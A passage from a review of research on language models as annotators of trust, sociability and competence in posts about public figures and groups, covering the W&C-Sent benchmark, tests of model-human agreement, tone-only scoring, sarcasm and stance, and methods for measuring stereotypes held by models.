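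Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. With the best prompt for each combination, 95 passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets, while Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, one of the models that Ayesh and colleagues tested, passed on 2 of 17. Results depended heavily on the task, and strong agreement among people didn't guarantee that a model would agree with them. On a dataset about loneliness, human agreement was 0.90, but replacing one person with a model cut it to between 0.18 and 0.61.

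### When people hardly agree

The margin in ALTRA-TEST grows as human agreement falls, so a useless model can pass if people barely agree with one another. In simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but began to pass below that level. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

Competence in W&C-Sent narrowly meets this condition, with an alpha of 0.30. A pass would mean that the model preserves the weak signal the annotators share. The level of human agreement does not predict whether models pass. Every model failed on a dataset about persuasion where agreement was 0.31, but several passed on two other datasets where it was 0.28.

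The data are worse for the social groups. Several of their alphas are below 0.30, and the lowest competence alphas are for religious people, environmentalists and nonreligious people. Anyone testing a model on these groups should compute each alpha first and stop if it is below 0.2. These three groups also have too few pairs, even in the whole dataset. Nonreligious people and environmentalists have far fewer than 100 each, and religious people have just over 100. The test has a good chance of giving a clear answer only for women.

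A model that passes can still have problems that matter for research on stereotypes. Omar and colleagues note that the test can't detect errors that the model shares with the annotators. If both read incompetence into neutral posts about women, the model will fit in well with the panel. A model may also agree with the panel as a whole but poorly with some of its members. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers drew ratings from all the annotators. When they tested 13 demographic groups of annotators separately, only one model passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. W&C-Sent has too few minority annotators for this check.

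### Texts that divide people

A model and a person can have the same accuracy and still make different mistakes. If models fail on texts that people find easy, their errors need a different explanation from human disagreement. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested for such differences on tasks from 14 political science studies. They took 100 texts from each study and asked a yes-or-no question about each, such as whether it contained negative campaigning or moral rhetoric. The three researchers, all doctoral students, labelled the texts independently, and 13 models followed the same written instructions.

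In the seven tasks on which people agreed most, the average alpha among the three people was 0.61, and all but the oldest model reached between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. Agreement was lower in the other seven tasks, both among the people (0.28) and between them and the same models (0.29 to 0.44). Overall, models agreed with people about as much as people agreed with one another.

Models also disagreed more, both with people and with each other, on texts that divided the human annotators. The researchers held out one person at a time and compared the models with that person. In the more reliable tasks, the models matched the held-out person on about 89 per cent of texts when the other two people agreed, and on 66 per cent when the other two disagreed. On a yes-or-no question, if the other two disagree, the held-out person is always in a two-to-one majority, so the 66 per cent is how often the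 models sided with the majority. Two randomly drawn models gave different labels about 8 per cent of the time when the three people were unanimous and 25 per cent of the time when they were split.

Nakamura and colleagues argue that such disagreement comes mainly from ambiguous texts and instructions, and that researchers shouldn't automatically count it as the model's error. They have good evidence about the instructions. When they rewrote the unclear definitions for one task, agreement among the human annotators rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models' agreement with the annotators reached between 0.54 and 0.64. The original 0.27 is close to the 0.30 for competence in W&C-Sent, where the guidelines are also inconsistent, so clearer guidelines might well help people and models there too. But two small models, including Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, did worse with the rewritten instructions,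 which were longer.

The argument about texts is less convincing for W&C-Sent, because readers can disagree about a text that isn't ambiguous. If half of the annotators miss a sarcastic remark about Hillary Clinton, the post will look contested, although the writer meant only one thing. A model that also misses the sarcasm is wrong, as are those annotators. Many of the political science tasks also involved topics such as taxes or finance, which are easier to recognise than a writer's view of someone's character. On the emotive rhetoric task, which was the closest to emotional judgement, the three people agreed no better than chance.

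The study also included 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the three researchers clearly less than the models did. W&C-Sent's annotators were also crowd workers, although Ayesh and colleagues screened them strictly. Their disagreements could therefore reflect more carelessness and less real ambiguity than those of three doctoral students working on their own study.

### Do models reproduce the spread of human ratings?

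Someone who wants to know how readers will react to a post may care about the range of reactions as well as the average. If a model were more uncertain about posts that people disagree on, researchers could find those posts by asking it the same question many times and measuring how much its answers vary.

Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, tried this with judgements of emotion. They used 2,000 Reddit comments labelled with 28 categories (27 emotions and neutral) and 2,000 sentences that people had rated for valence, arousal and dominance. Four models each judged every text 40 times across four settings of temperature, which controls how random the answers are, giving 640,000 responses in total.

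For the Reddit comments, the researchers measured the spread of answers with entropy, which is zero when all answers are the same and rises as they spread more evenly over more labels. The entropy of the models' answers correlated with that of the human labels at only 0.20 to 0.24. RoBERTa, a much smaller model that other developers had fine-tuned on comments from the same collection, reached 0.47, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

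Repeated answers from one model are a poor substitute for answers from different people, as Inoshita and colleagues acknowledge. People disagree because they have different backgrounds and read the context differently, while raising the temperature only makes one model's choices more random. Comparing different models gave better results in the political science study. Researchers who want to find the posts in W&C-Sent that divide readers should therefore probably compare several models before running one model many times.

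The sentence ratings are relevant to competence because W&C-Sent treats dominance as part of competence. The models' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.49 to 0.67 for valence, but only 0.19 to 0.34 for dominance. People had rated how each sentence made them feel as readers, which is different from judging how powerful a writer thinks someone is. Still, the weak correlations for dominance resemble the models' trouble with competence, and they appeared in four models that Ayesh and colleagues did not test.

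A low average error can be misleading. In the same results, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters had the lowest error on the sentence ratings, largely because its ratings stayed near the middle of the scale. They had standard deviations of 0.24 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for people, and their correlation with human ratings was the lowest of the four models for valence and dominance. A model that avoids extreme labels could similarly get good within-one accuracy on W&C-Sent. Reporting the spread of each model's labels beside its accuracy would reveal this problem.

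A model that always gives the most typical answer can also pass a replacement test, even though it hides real differences between readers. In 49 of the 71 combinations that passed ALTRA-TEST, adding the model raised the panel's agreement. Higher agreement is welcome if researchers want one label per post. For studies of disagreement, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of the test, in which a model fails if it raises agreement by more than the margin.

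### Comparison with trained annotators

Annotators with more training might set a higher standard than crowd workers. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people at two levels of training. Twenty-four linguistics students spent a semester learning to label evaluative language in transcripts of TED talks. They first decided whether a sentence was evaluative and, if it was, whether it expressed a feeling, judged a person's behaviour or character, or assessed a thing. The second category is the closest to rating someone's traits. A senior researcher experienced with the scheme labelled 440 sentences as the standard.

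The students did not agree well. Agreement on whether a sentence was evaluative was above 0.50 in only four of the eleven subject areas. Alpha for the type of evaluation ranged from slightly below zero to 0.54. The students' agreement with the senior researcher was lowest, on average, for judgements of people. Students often lost track of who or what the speaker was evaluating, or noticed only one of two evaluations in a long sentence. W&C-Sent avoids part of this problem by naming the target.

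A fine-tuned model reached an F1 score of 0.77 against the senior researcher's labels, and Imamovic and colleagues conclude that models can help with complex annotation. The result is encouraging but doesn't show that the model reads evaluations as well as an expert. None of the students was a native speaker of English, and the researchers attribute the students' low agreement partly to tiredness and lack of interest. An F1 score also isn't comparable with an alpha. Most importantly, the study had only one expert, so nobody knows how well a second expert would have matched the first.

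The choice of expert can change the result a great deal. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, compared Llama 3.1 with nine experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. When given no examples of an expert's scoring, the model matched one expert's scores exactly 34 per cent of the time and another's only 2 per cent. A researcher who had hired only one of these experts could have reported either figure. For W&C-Sent, ratings from four to seven ordinary readers are noisy but still a safer standard than one specialist's labels.

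## Finding out whether models read traits or only tone

A model could match most of the labels in W&C-Sent without telling the three traits apart. It would only need to detect whether the writer likes or dislikes the target, then rate every trait "high" for a friendly post and "low" for a hostile one. Such a tone-only scorer could not detect mixed stereotypes, such as a writer's view that rich people are able but cold.

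Good overall scores don't rule this out. In 159 of the 1,633 pairs, one trait has the opposite sign to the other two, and 352 of the coarse labels are neutral. A tone-only scorer would get these roughly 510 labels wrong. But if it always judged the writer's attitude correctly, it would get the remaining 90 per cent of the 4,899 labels right, whereas GPT-4o averaged 76 per cent across the three traits. (The estimate is rough, because the signs come from average ratings and the coarse labels from majority votes.)

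### How closely the traits follow tone

SemEval-2016 has labels for stance and for sentiment, meaning whether a post is positive or negative overall, whatever its target. Ayesh and colleagues compared both sets of labels with the trait ratings on the 854 pairs that have the same target in the two datasets. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Trait | Correlation with stance | Correlation with sentiment |
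|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Sociability | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Competence | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The median trust rating was -2 for posts against the target and +2 for posts in favour. Competence ratings followed stance less closely. Posts against the target averaged -1.4 for trust but only -0.5 for competence, so quite a few writers probably attacked the target without presenting them as weak or incapable.

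The traits also correlate with one another, and tone could be the reason. A partial correlation estimates how closely two things would still go together if a third stayed the same. For trust (T) and competence (C), with sentiment (X) held fixed, it is

(r_TC − r_TX × r_CX) / √((1 − r_TX²)(1 − r_CX²))

where each r is the correlation between the two things named after it. With the published figures this gives

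(0.67 − 0.72 × 0.61) / √((1 − 0.72²)(1 − 0.61²)) = 0.42

If the sentiment labels captured everything that trust and competence have in common, the remaining correlation would be close to 0 instead of 0.42. Some of it may arise because writers who think a politician is dishonest often also think he is incompetent. But the labels put mild irritation in the same category as the wish that sharks would tear someone apart, so differences in the strength of the hostility could also produce the 0.42. The figure is also approximate, because the correlations with sentiment come from the 854 shared pairs and the correlation between trust and competence comes from the whole dataset.

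The next table gives the same calculation for each pair of traits. The last column divides each correlation by the square root of the product of the two traits' reliabilities, which estimates what the correlation would be if the ratings contained no noise.

| Traits | Correlation | With sentiment held fixed | Without rating noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and sociability | 0.79 | 0.56 | about 0.95 |
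| Sociability and competence | 0.68 | 0.43 | about 0.89 |
| Trust and competence | 0.67 | 0.42 | about 0.85 |

By this estimate, trust and sociability are almost the same in these posts. Ayesh and colleagues also report very few pairs in which the two have opposite signs. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a model distinguishes an honest person from a friendly one. It is more likely to show whether a model distinguishes competence from the other two.

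### Posts that tone alone gets wrong

The 159 pairs with opposite signs test whether a model reads traits or only tone much better than overall accuracy does. One of them is the post that calls Clinton "a lying, conniving, murderous, cheat", which annotators rated -3 for trust, -3 for sociability and +1 for competence. A tone-only scorer would rate all three low because the post is hostile, which is right for trust and sociability but wrong for competence. For a post that calls someone kind but hopeless, it would have to get either the kindness or the hopelessness wrong.

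Ayesh and colleagues give no model scores for this subset, so we don't yet know how much of GPT-4o's success depends on tone. A scorer that reads only tone can still get the sign right for two of the three traits in every pair, for an average accuracy of 67 per cent. A fairer measure is the share of pairs in which the model gets all three signs right, which is zero for a tone-only scorer.

The test set probably contains only about 32 of these pairs, which would give a margin of error of up to 17 percentage points. Running prompted models on all 159 pairs reduces the margin to about 8 points. Researchers should also leave out pairs whose scores are close to zero. If trust averages -0.2 and competence +0.2, another group of annotators could easily have reversed both signs.

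A model could pass this test without being good at noticing respect for someone's ability. The benchmark defines competence so broadly that a villain counts as competent, and the prompts include that rule. A model could get the Clinton post right by applying the rule to the word "conniving". The few-shot prompt for competence makes this even easier, because one of its examples gives +2 to an invented candidate who hides information and lies, so zero-shot prompts are better for this test.

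Another approach is to look at the size of the gap between a post's trust and competence scores and ask whether the model's gap matches the human one. This uses every pair, but the human gaps are very noisy. If both traits are on the same scale, the reliability of the gap is

(average reliability of the two traits − their correlation) / (1 − their correlation)

which is (0.79 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67), or 0.36. Even a perfect predictor's gaps would correlate with the human ones at only about 0.60.

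A simpler check, which needs no special subset, is to ask the model only how favourable the writer is to the target and use that answer as the score for all three traits. If it matches the human ratings as well as the model's separate trait scores do, the separate scores are no evidence that the model reads traits. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) reports this kind of result for essays by language learners. Models' overall scores sometimes matched the human scores for a particular quality better than their direct ratings of that quality did. One human rater's overall scores also correlated more strongly with the reference scores for logicality (0.76) than the rater's own logicality scores did (0.72).

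Strong correlations between a model's trait scores don't prove that it reads only tone, because the traits do tend to go together in the posts. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that grade essays, makes the same point about the halo effect. The models' scores for different qualities of an essay correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, but good essays are often good in several ways. After an adjustment for this, the average correlation was 0.26, with a range of 0.15 to 0.49 across the models. The adjusted figure depends heavily on the method, since the same human raters had values of 0.00 to 0.26 under one version of the adjustment and 0.36 to 0.59 under another.

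### Do models keep the traits apart internally?

In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) studied three small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model write messages from imaginary chatbot users with particular traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". Then they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a label from the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. At their best, the probes recovered both warmth and competence well, with F1 scores between about 0.75 and 0.90.

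On real messages that people had sent to chatbots, the correlation between the probes' warmth and competence predictions ranged from -0.12 to -0.27. If the models represented only tone, it should have been strongly positive. This is evidence against the tone-only explanation, but the probes' training data weakens it. Deas and McKeown trained the probes on every combination of warm or cold with competent or incompetent, so the two traits were nearly unrelated in that data, and the probes may have learned to distinguish them from it.

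The probes also measured a model's impression of the person writing the message, whereas W&C-Sent concerns what the writer thinks of someone else. A model also may not use all the information it contains when it answers a question. When Deas and McKeown asked the models directly whether a message's writer seemed competent, the answers matched the intended trait only 60 to 65 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

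Their study includes a method that would suit W&C-Sent. To check the messages, they showed people pairs of messages that differed in only one trait, such as one from a "friendly and unintelligent" user and one from an "unapproachable and unintelligent" user. Researchers could write pairs of posts about a named target in the same way. If only the target's friendliness increased, a model that reads only tone would raise both its warmth and competence scores, while a model that reads traits would raise only the warmth score.

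### The retreat to neutral

The main analysis of errors on W&C-Sent covers 102 few-shot answers, 39 from GPT-4o and 63 from Qwen2.5. Ayesh and colleagues chose answers that were far from both the human label and the model's answer without examples. Most of the errors were neutral answers, including 32 of GPT-4o's 39 and apparently all of Qwen2.5's. The models also misread sarcasm, sometimes treating an ironic post as neutral and sometimes judging a sarcastic remark too harshly, as with the jokes about Clinton and "sniper fire".

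Ayesh and colleagues suggest that the examples made the models too cautious and made them give too much weight to surface features such as capitals and exclamation marks. They don't say how many of the errors involved sarcasm or capitals. It is also unclear why capitals would produce neutral answers, since people mostly use them to express strong feelings. Because of how Ayesh and colleagues chose the cases, the errors show what the examples changed and may not be typical of the models' mistakes.

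A tone-only scorer would not make this mistake, because most of the posts are obviously hostile or friendly. It would also label competence more accurately than any model in the paper. Even if competence were the trait that differed in sign from the others in all 159 opposite-sign pairs, a scorer that always judged the writer's attitude correctly would get about 80 per cent of the coarse competence labels right. GPT-4o got 63 per cent and GPT-5.2 got 49 per cent, so these models are not just copying the tone when they rate competence.

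Some of the neutral answers may be better than the human labels. In the post about getting Obama out of the White House, for example, annotators could only have inferred distrust from the writer's hostility. The prompt forbids adding information that isn't in the text and defines neutral to include traits the writer doesn't express. A model that follows these instructions literally will answer neutral and be marked wrong.

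This defence doesn't cover the post about Kim Jong-un's unicorns, which indirectly expresses contempt for Trump's abilities. A neutral answer there means that the model missed the joke. Anyone repeating the error analysis should count such indirect posts separately from those the defence covers, because a prompt that encourages models to infer more would reduce errors on the indirect posts but might make the models rely more on tone.

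Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, found a similar retreat in stance detection, using 1,249 posts from SemEval-2016, the source of most of W&C-Sent. They scored how much inference each post demands on seven scales from 0 to 4, such as whether the post names the target, whether it is sarcastic and whether the reader needs background knowledge. Their index combines the average of the seven scores with the highest one:

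0.65 × (average / 4) + 0.35 × (highest / 4)

Suppose a sarcastic post scores 4 for indirectness, 4 for the mismatch between its cheerful wording and hostile meaning, and 0 on the other five scales. Its average score of 1.14 adds 0.19 to the index and its highest score adds 0.35, for a total of 0.54. The highest score counts separately because a single serious obstacle can make a post hard.

On easy posts, with an index between 0.1 and 0.2, GPT-4o-mini answered "none" (no stance) 1 per cent of the time and was correct 86 per cent of the time. On the hardest posts, above 0.8, it answered "none" 75 per cent of the time and was correct 38 per cent of the time. GPT-4o did better overall but answered "none" even more often on the hard posts. On easier posts, the models' typical mistake was to label a post as opposing the target when it did not.

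Niu and Zhang also tried 15 ways to improve the results on 187 hard posts, including worked examples, step-by-step reasoning, Wikipedia articles and debates between models. Most of them reduced one type of error but increased the other. Prompts that encouraged inference produced fewer "none" answers but more invented stances, and cautious prompts did the reverse. The main weakness of the study is that GPT-4o-mini scored the difficulty of the posts. Two other models gave similar scores, but Niu and Zhang did not check the scores against human judgements.

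### Worked examples that contradict one another

The few-shot prompts for W&C-Sent contradict themselves about when to infer a trait from tone. Each prompt for the fine labels has at least one example where the trait score is based on the writer's general attitude, and at least one where the score is 0 because the text doesn't express the trait.

| Trait | Score follows from the writer's attitude | Score is 0 |
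|---|---|---|
| Trust | excitement about how much money an invented candidate has raised: +2 | the "grown ups" post about religious people |
| Sociability | "Hillary's brand of experience we do not need!": -1 | a complaint that the United States lacks paid maternity leave (target: women) |
| Competence | excitement about an invented senator's campaign gear: +1 | a writer's remark that an old poem of theirs now looks "kind of dumb" (target: religious people) |

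The explanation for the example about Clinton's experience almost describes scoring by tone alone. According to it, the post does not portray her as antisocial or unhelpful, but she still gets -1 for sociability because the tone is dismissive. A model that followed this example would lower sociability for every hostile post, while one that followed the maternity leave example would answer neutral unless the post described how the target treats people.

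The example about Emmanuel Macron is worse. The text never mentions him, yet according to the explanation it "references Macron" and presents him as supporting the struggle against LGBT discrimination. The poem also has nothing to do with its target, but the prompt correctly gives it a 0.

The scores don't support blaming these examples for the few-shot failures. The coarse prompts for trust and sociability contain neither the examples in the middle column nor the one about Macron, yet accuracy still fell in eleven of twelve comparisons when examples were added. On the fine labels for sociability, where the prompts did include the examples about Macron and Clinton's experience, three models improved and three got worse. The neutral examples, which the coarse prompts do include, are a more likely cause of the neutral answers. Researchers could check this by replacing one example at a time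 and rerunning the test, which would take little compute with a dataset this small.

### Sarcasm and targets in newer models

Sarcasm matters here because the writer's tone differs from the tone of the words. A model that takes a sarcastic compliment literally gets all three traits wrong, so opposite-sign pairs would not reveal the cause.

Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) report the most pessimistic recent results in *CEI*. They wrote 300 short scenes in which someone speaks indirectly, and asked seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, which of eight emotions the speaker felt. The best model was right 25 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. The models did worst on sarcasm, averaging 15 per cent, although the human annotators agreed more about sarcasm than about any other kind of indirect speech. Neither worked examples nor step-by-step reasoning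 helped.

These figures measure models' understanding of sarcasm less well than they seem to. In one scene, a programmer accidentally wipes out most of a day's work and a teammate says, "Well, that went... great." The correct answer is sadness. A model that answered "anger" would be marked wrong even though it had clearly understood that the teammate didn't mean "great". In ten cases, models answered "sarcasm", which wasn't on the list of emotions, and Chun and colleagues converted this to "disgust". They also counted unreadable answers as errors, and with the plain prompt, 37 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and 28 per cent of GPT-5-mini's were unreadable. Agreement among the annotators was also low, with a kappa of 0.25 for sarcasm.

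*VakyArth* (2026), a test of implied meaning in Indian languages, has clearer examples of literal reading. In one, a character arrives late and an aunt says in Punjabi that the VIP has arrived and the programme can start. All five models interpreted this as a sincere welcome. They also interpreted a Malayalam-speaking father's complaint that he couldn't even breathe in his own house as a literal breathing problem. But the question format made a large difference. On Hindi questions about implied meaning, Gemma 4 was right 91 per cent of the time when choosing an answer from a list, but only 30 per cent of the time when deciding whether a statement followed from the text. These results don't show how often current models misread sarcasm in English posts about politicians, since their training data probably contains far more examples of it.

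There is better evidence on whether models can separate a writer's view of the target from the tone of the surrounding text. *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) describes work from 2024 which found that a text's sentiment and the models' own leanings towards particular targets both biased language models' stance judgements. *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?* (2025) reports that adding a passage about the target from Wikipedia or a web search tended to make stance judgements worse. The models' answers shifted towards the stance and sentiment of the added passage, although it contained no information about the writer's view. Fine-tuning reduced the problem but did not remove it. For W&C-Sent, this is a reason to give models only the post, even when a joke depends on background knowledge.

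Newer models are much better at finding the direction of a writer's attitude. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested several on 3,006 English text-target pairs and 2,584 Chinese conversations about targets ranging from names to whole claims. GPT-5.6 got 79 per cent of the English labels and 75 per cent of the Chinese ones right, and Claude Sonnet 5 got 75 and 73 per cent. Both could probably do better, because Li and colleagues turned off extended reasoning and gave these two models many texts at once.

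In the Chinese conversations, only 35 of GPT-5.6's roughly 655 errors confused support with opposition. The other 95 per cent or so involved the neutral label, which the model either chose wrongly or missed. It mainly had trouble deciding whether a speaker had expressed a view at all, as the models also did in W&C-Sent.

A tone-only scorer has to detect only whether the writer is for or against the target. A model that does this as well as GPT-5.6 could score high on W&C-Sent without reading any traits. As models improve, overall accuracy will therefore become less informative and the opposite-sign pairs more important.

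## Measuring the stereotypes a model holds

Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot for 400 short stories about nurses and 400 about engineers, to find out which characters seem warmer and which seem more capable. Paying people to rate 800 stories is expensive, so the researcher may instead use a trait scorer, which is any model or word list that scores text for trust, sociability or competence. The researcher can first use W&C-Sent to check whether the scorer agrees with human readers, and this check is W&C-Sent's main contribution to research on stereotypes. Ayesh and colleagues list bias and stereotype evaluation among its uses, but they did not try it.

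They also warn that systems built with their data may be unreliable on single texts and on texts unlike the original posts. Averaging reduces the first problem but not the second. If a scorer's errors on single stories are random, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the error in the average of 400 stories has a standard deviation of only 0.05 (1/√400). But a scorer that does well on angry posts about politicians may misjudge polite stories about invented engineers in the same way every time, so people should still rate a sample of the stories.

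The benchmark measures how well a model scores text, not how it portrays people in the stories it writes, even when the same model does both. We can't infer how GPT-5.2 would portray a female engineer from its low score for competence, and we couldn't infer it from a high score.

### Choosing between two sentences

A well-known way to test directly for stereotypes is to compare the probabilities a model gives to two sentences. For *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020), American crowd workers wrote 16,995 items about 321 terms for people, covering gender, profession, race and religion. Each item has one option that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it and one that makes no sense. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft", "determined" and "fish". Five other workers classified each item's options, and the researchers kept the 83 per cent of items on which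 at least three agreed.

The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gives to the options. The language score (L) is the percentage of comparisons in which the model prefers a meaningful option to the meaningless one. The stereotype score (S) is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, and the ideal is 50. A combined score runs from 0 to 100:

L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

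GPT-2 large, for example, scored 88.3 × 39.9 / 50, or 70.5.

| System | Language score | Stereotype score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 88.3 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| BERT-large | 85.8 | 59.3 | 69.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 68.2 | 50.5 | 67.5 |
| Always the more negative option | 65.1 | 60.8 | 51.1 |
| Random choice | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The fourth row is a baseline that ignores the group and picks whichever option sounds more negative. Its stereotype score is higher than that of any single model in the test, so a score of about 60 could come from a preference for negative wording. RoBERTa-base scored close to 50, the score for no stereotyping, but this is weak evidence that it holds few stereotypes. It also chose a meaningless option over a meaningful one in nearly a third of comparisons, and a model that chooses badly will score closer to 50 whatever associations it has learned.

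An average of 50 can also hide opposite preferences. A combination of three models scored 77.8 for "mother" and 46.6 for "Muslim". Nadeem and colleagues could not explain the low score for "Muslim", given that workers used the word "terrorist" in a fifth of the stereotypes they wrote for that term.

In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues criticised StereoSet and three other benchmarks built from contrasting sentences. They argued that such benchmarks often lack a clear statement of what they measure. Some items state facts instead of stereotypes, some sentence pairs differ in more than one way, and some supposed anti-stereotypes don't express a stereotype but don't contradict one either.

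In the "soft" and "determined" item, softness concerns warmth and determination concerns assertiveness, so the two aren't opposites. A model that associates girls with both must still favour one, and the score can't show whether it also associates them with the other. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge a different problem with the item "The chef made ___ food", where the stereotype is "delicious" and the anti-stereotype is "disgusting". Most chefs probably do make good food, but the test's ideal model would have no preference between the two words.

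Later researchers have mostly responded by repairing the data. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) accepts that StereoSet and a similar dataset, CrowS-Pairs, contain considerable noise, and describes cleaning both according to Blodgett and colleagues' guidelines. *StereoDetect* (2025) reworks the public part of StereoSet to train programs to detect stereotypes in text. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) had already reported that crowd workers confirmed 80 per cent of a sample of its own items and 62 per cent of a sample from StereoSet.

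Better items remove some of the errors, but a choice between two sentences still shows only which one the model prefers. It can't show that a model treats a group as warm but incapable. However, StereoSet is still in use, and *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) calls it a foundational work.

### Words that accompany a group's name

Trait ratings allow a more detailed description. Mohammad demonstrates two ways to get one from his word list. The simpler is to look up the group's name. "Disabled" has a very low competence score and "criminal" has a very low warmth score, but many group names, including "muslim", "jew" and "lgbtq", aren't on the list.

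The other method scores a group by the words that appear near its name. Mohammad searched 3.1 million posts written in the United States and Canada between 2015 and 2021 for those that mention a group. The group's warmth score is the share of high-warmth words in those posts minus the share of low-warmth words, and its competence score is calculated the same way. If 60 per cent of the words were warm and 10 per cent cold, the warmth score would be 0.50, which is roughly the average for all the posts. A group can therefore have a positive score and still be colder than average, so Mohammad compares each group with the overall average.

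Posts that mention Muslims, Jews or immigrants scored low on warmth. Posts about elderly people scored high on warmth and low on competence, as the stereotype content model predicts. Words for men were generally associated with more competence and words for women with more warmth, but "grandfather" had the highest warmth score of the family terms. For "homosexual", the trust score was much lower than the sociability score, a difference that a single warmth score would not have shown.

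Mohammad also compared how Canadians and Americans write about each other. Judging by their posts, Canadians see themselves as more competent and much warmer than Americans. Americans also seem to see themselves as more competent, but they seem to see Canadians as warmer, so on warmth a national stereotype apparently outweighed the usual preference for one's own group.

Scores like these were stable from year to year, but this doesn't show that the words describe the group. A post that condemns a hateful attack on a mosque is full of cold words, which lower the score for Muslims even though the writer is defending them. Similarly, people rated the word "God" as highly competent, but posts that mention it scored lower on competence than posts about many other targets. Mohammad therefore advises researchers to say that the use of trust words around a group has changed, rather than that trust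 in the group has changed.

These case studies measure stereotypes in people's posts. Mohammad suggests applying the list to text written by AI systems, which would need no new method. A scorer tested on W&C-Sent could improve on the list because it rates how a text presents a named target. It could in principle detect that the post about the mosque isn't hostile to Muslims.

### Asking for ratings, then for decisions

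Researchers can also ask a model directly what a group is like. In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, Di, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked six models for their "default impression" of the residents of each of China's 34 provincial-level regions. The models rated four warmth traits, such as friendliness and trustworthiness, and four competence traits, such as intelligence and ambition, from 1 to 5. Di and colleagues wrote the prompts in Chinese and averaged the answers over five runs.

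The models gave different regions quite different ratings. For two of the models, the highest and lowest regions on ambition were three points apart, out of a possible four. Average ratings for the traits ranged from 3.19 to 4.17, so the models' descriptions were still mostly favourable.

Ratings of warmth and competence correlated negatively in all six models, from -0.56 in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to -0.16 in GPT-5.4. With 34 regions, a correlation of -0.16 could easily be chance, but the other five correlations were statistically significant. The negative correlation makes the ratings more like people's views of groups than like the posts in W&C-Sent, where the two traits rise together.

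Models from different companies also ranked the regions in much the same order. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.88 for competence and 0.76 for warmth. Translating the prompts into English changed some models' average ratings but mostly kept the regions in the same order, with correlations of at least 0.75. These patterns are therefore unlikely to be due only to one prompt or one company's training.

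Ratings may not affect what a model does, so Di and colleagues also had the models choose between two candidates who differed only in their region. The nine tasks covered education, work and social life, and included choices about research opportunities, jobs of different prestige and romantic partners. On each task, each model compared every pair of regions in both orders, making 10,098 choices across the nine tasks. A region's score on a task is the share of its comparisons in which the model chose the candidate from that region.

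In 20 of the 54 combinations of model and task, one region won every comparison and another lost every one. Di and colleagues measure the severity of bias as the standard deviation of the regions' scores. The next table shows this measure averaged over the eight traits and over the nine tasks.

| Model | Spread of ratings (1 to 5) | Spread of choices (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
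| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

Claude Sonnet 5 shows the least bias in its ratings and, with Qwen3.7-Plus, the most in its choices. But the second column, for choices, measures how consistent a model's preferences are, not how strong. A model that ranked the 34 regions and always chose the higher-ranked one would give them scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/33, however slight its preferences. The standard deviation of those scores is 0.30, the highest possible. A model that chose at random would get about 0.06 or less. All six models are close to the maximum, so the differences between them are little help in judging which is more prejudiced.

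The results still show that region alone reliably decides these choices. To measure how strong the preference is, researchers could give one candidate slightly better qualifications and see how large the advantage must be to change the model's choice. They could also let the model answer that the candidates are equally good, because the present design makes it pick one even if it would otherwise give that answer.

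The models' ratings don't always match their choices. Across the 31 mainland regions, warmth ratings fell slightly as income per person rose, with an average correlation of -0.31. Yet in the social tasks, which covered romance, cooperation and trust, the models favoured people from richer regions, with a correlation of 0.72. Someone who saw only the warmth ratings would expect the models to prefer friends and partners from poorer regions.

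### Free descriptions

A rating scale can measure only the traits it lists. In *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) let the models choose the traits. The researchers took 1,366 terms for 87 American social categories, from accountants to welfare recipients, and asked ChatGPT 3.5, Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x7B for 50 single words that most Americans would use to describe each one. These models are now old.

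Nicolas and Caliskan sorted the answers with word lists and also grouped them by similarity of meaning. Fourteen kinds of content, including health, appearance and religious or political beliefs, covered between 88 and 94 per cent of the answers. Warmth and competence were the most common subjects, but alone they covered only about 54 per cent for ChatGPT and Mixtral and 63 per cent for Llama 3. A test limited to these two would miss much of the content, such as an association between poor people and unhappiness.

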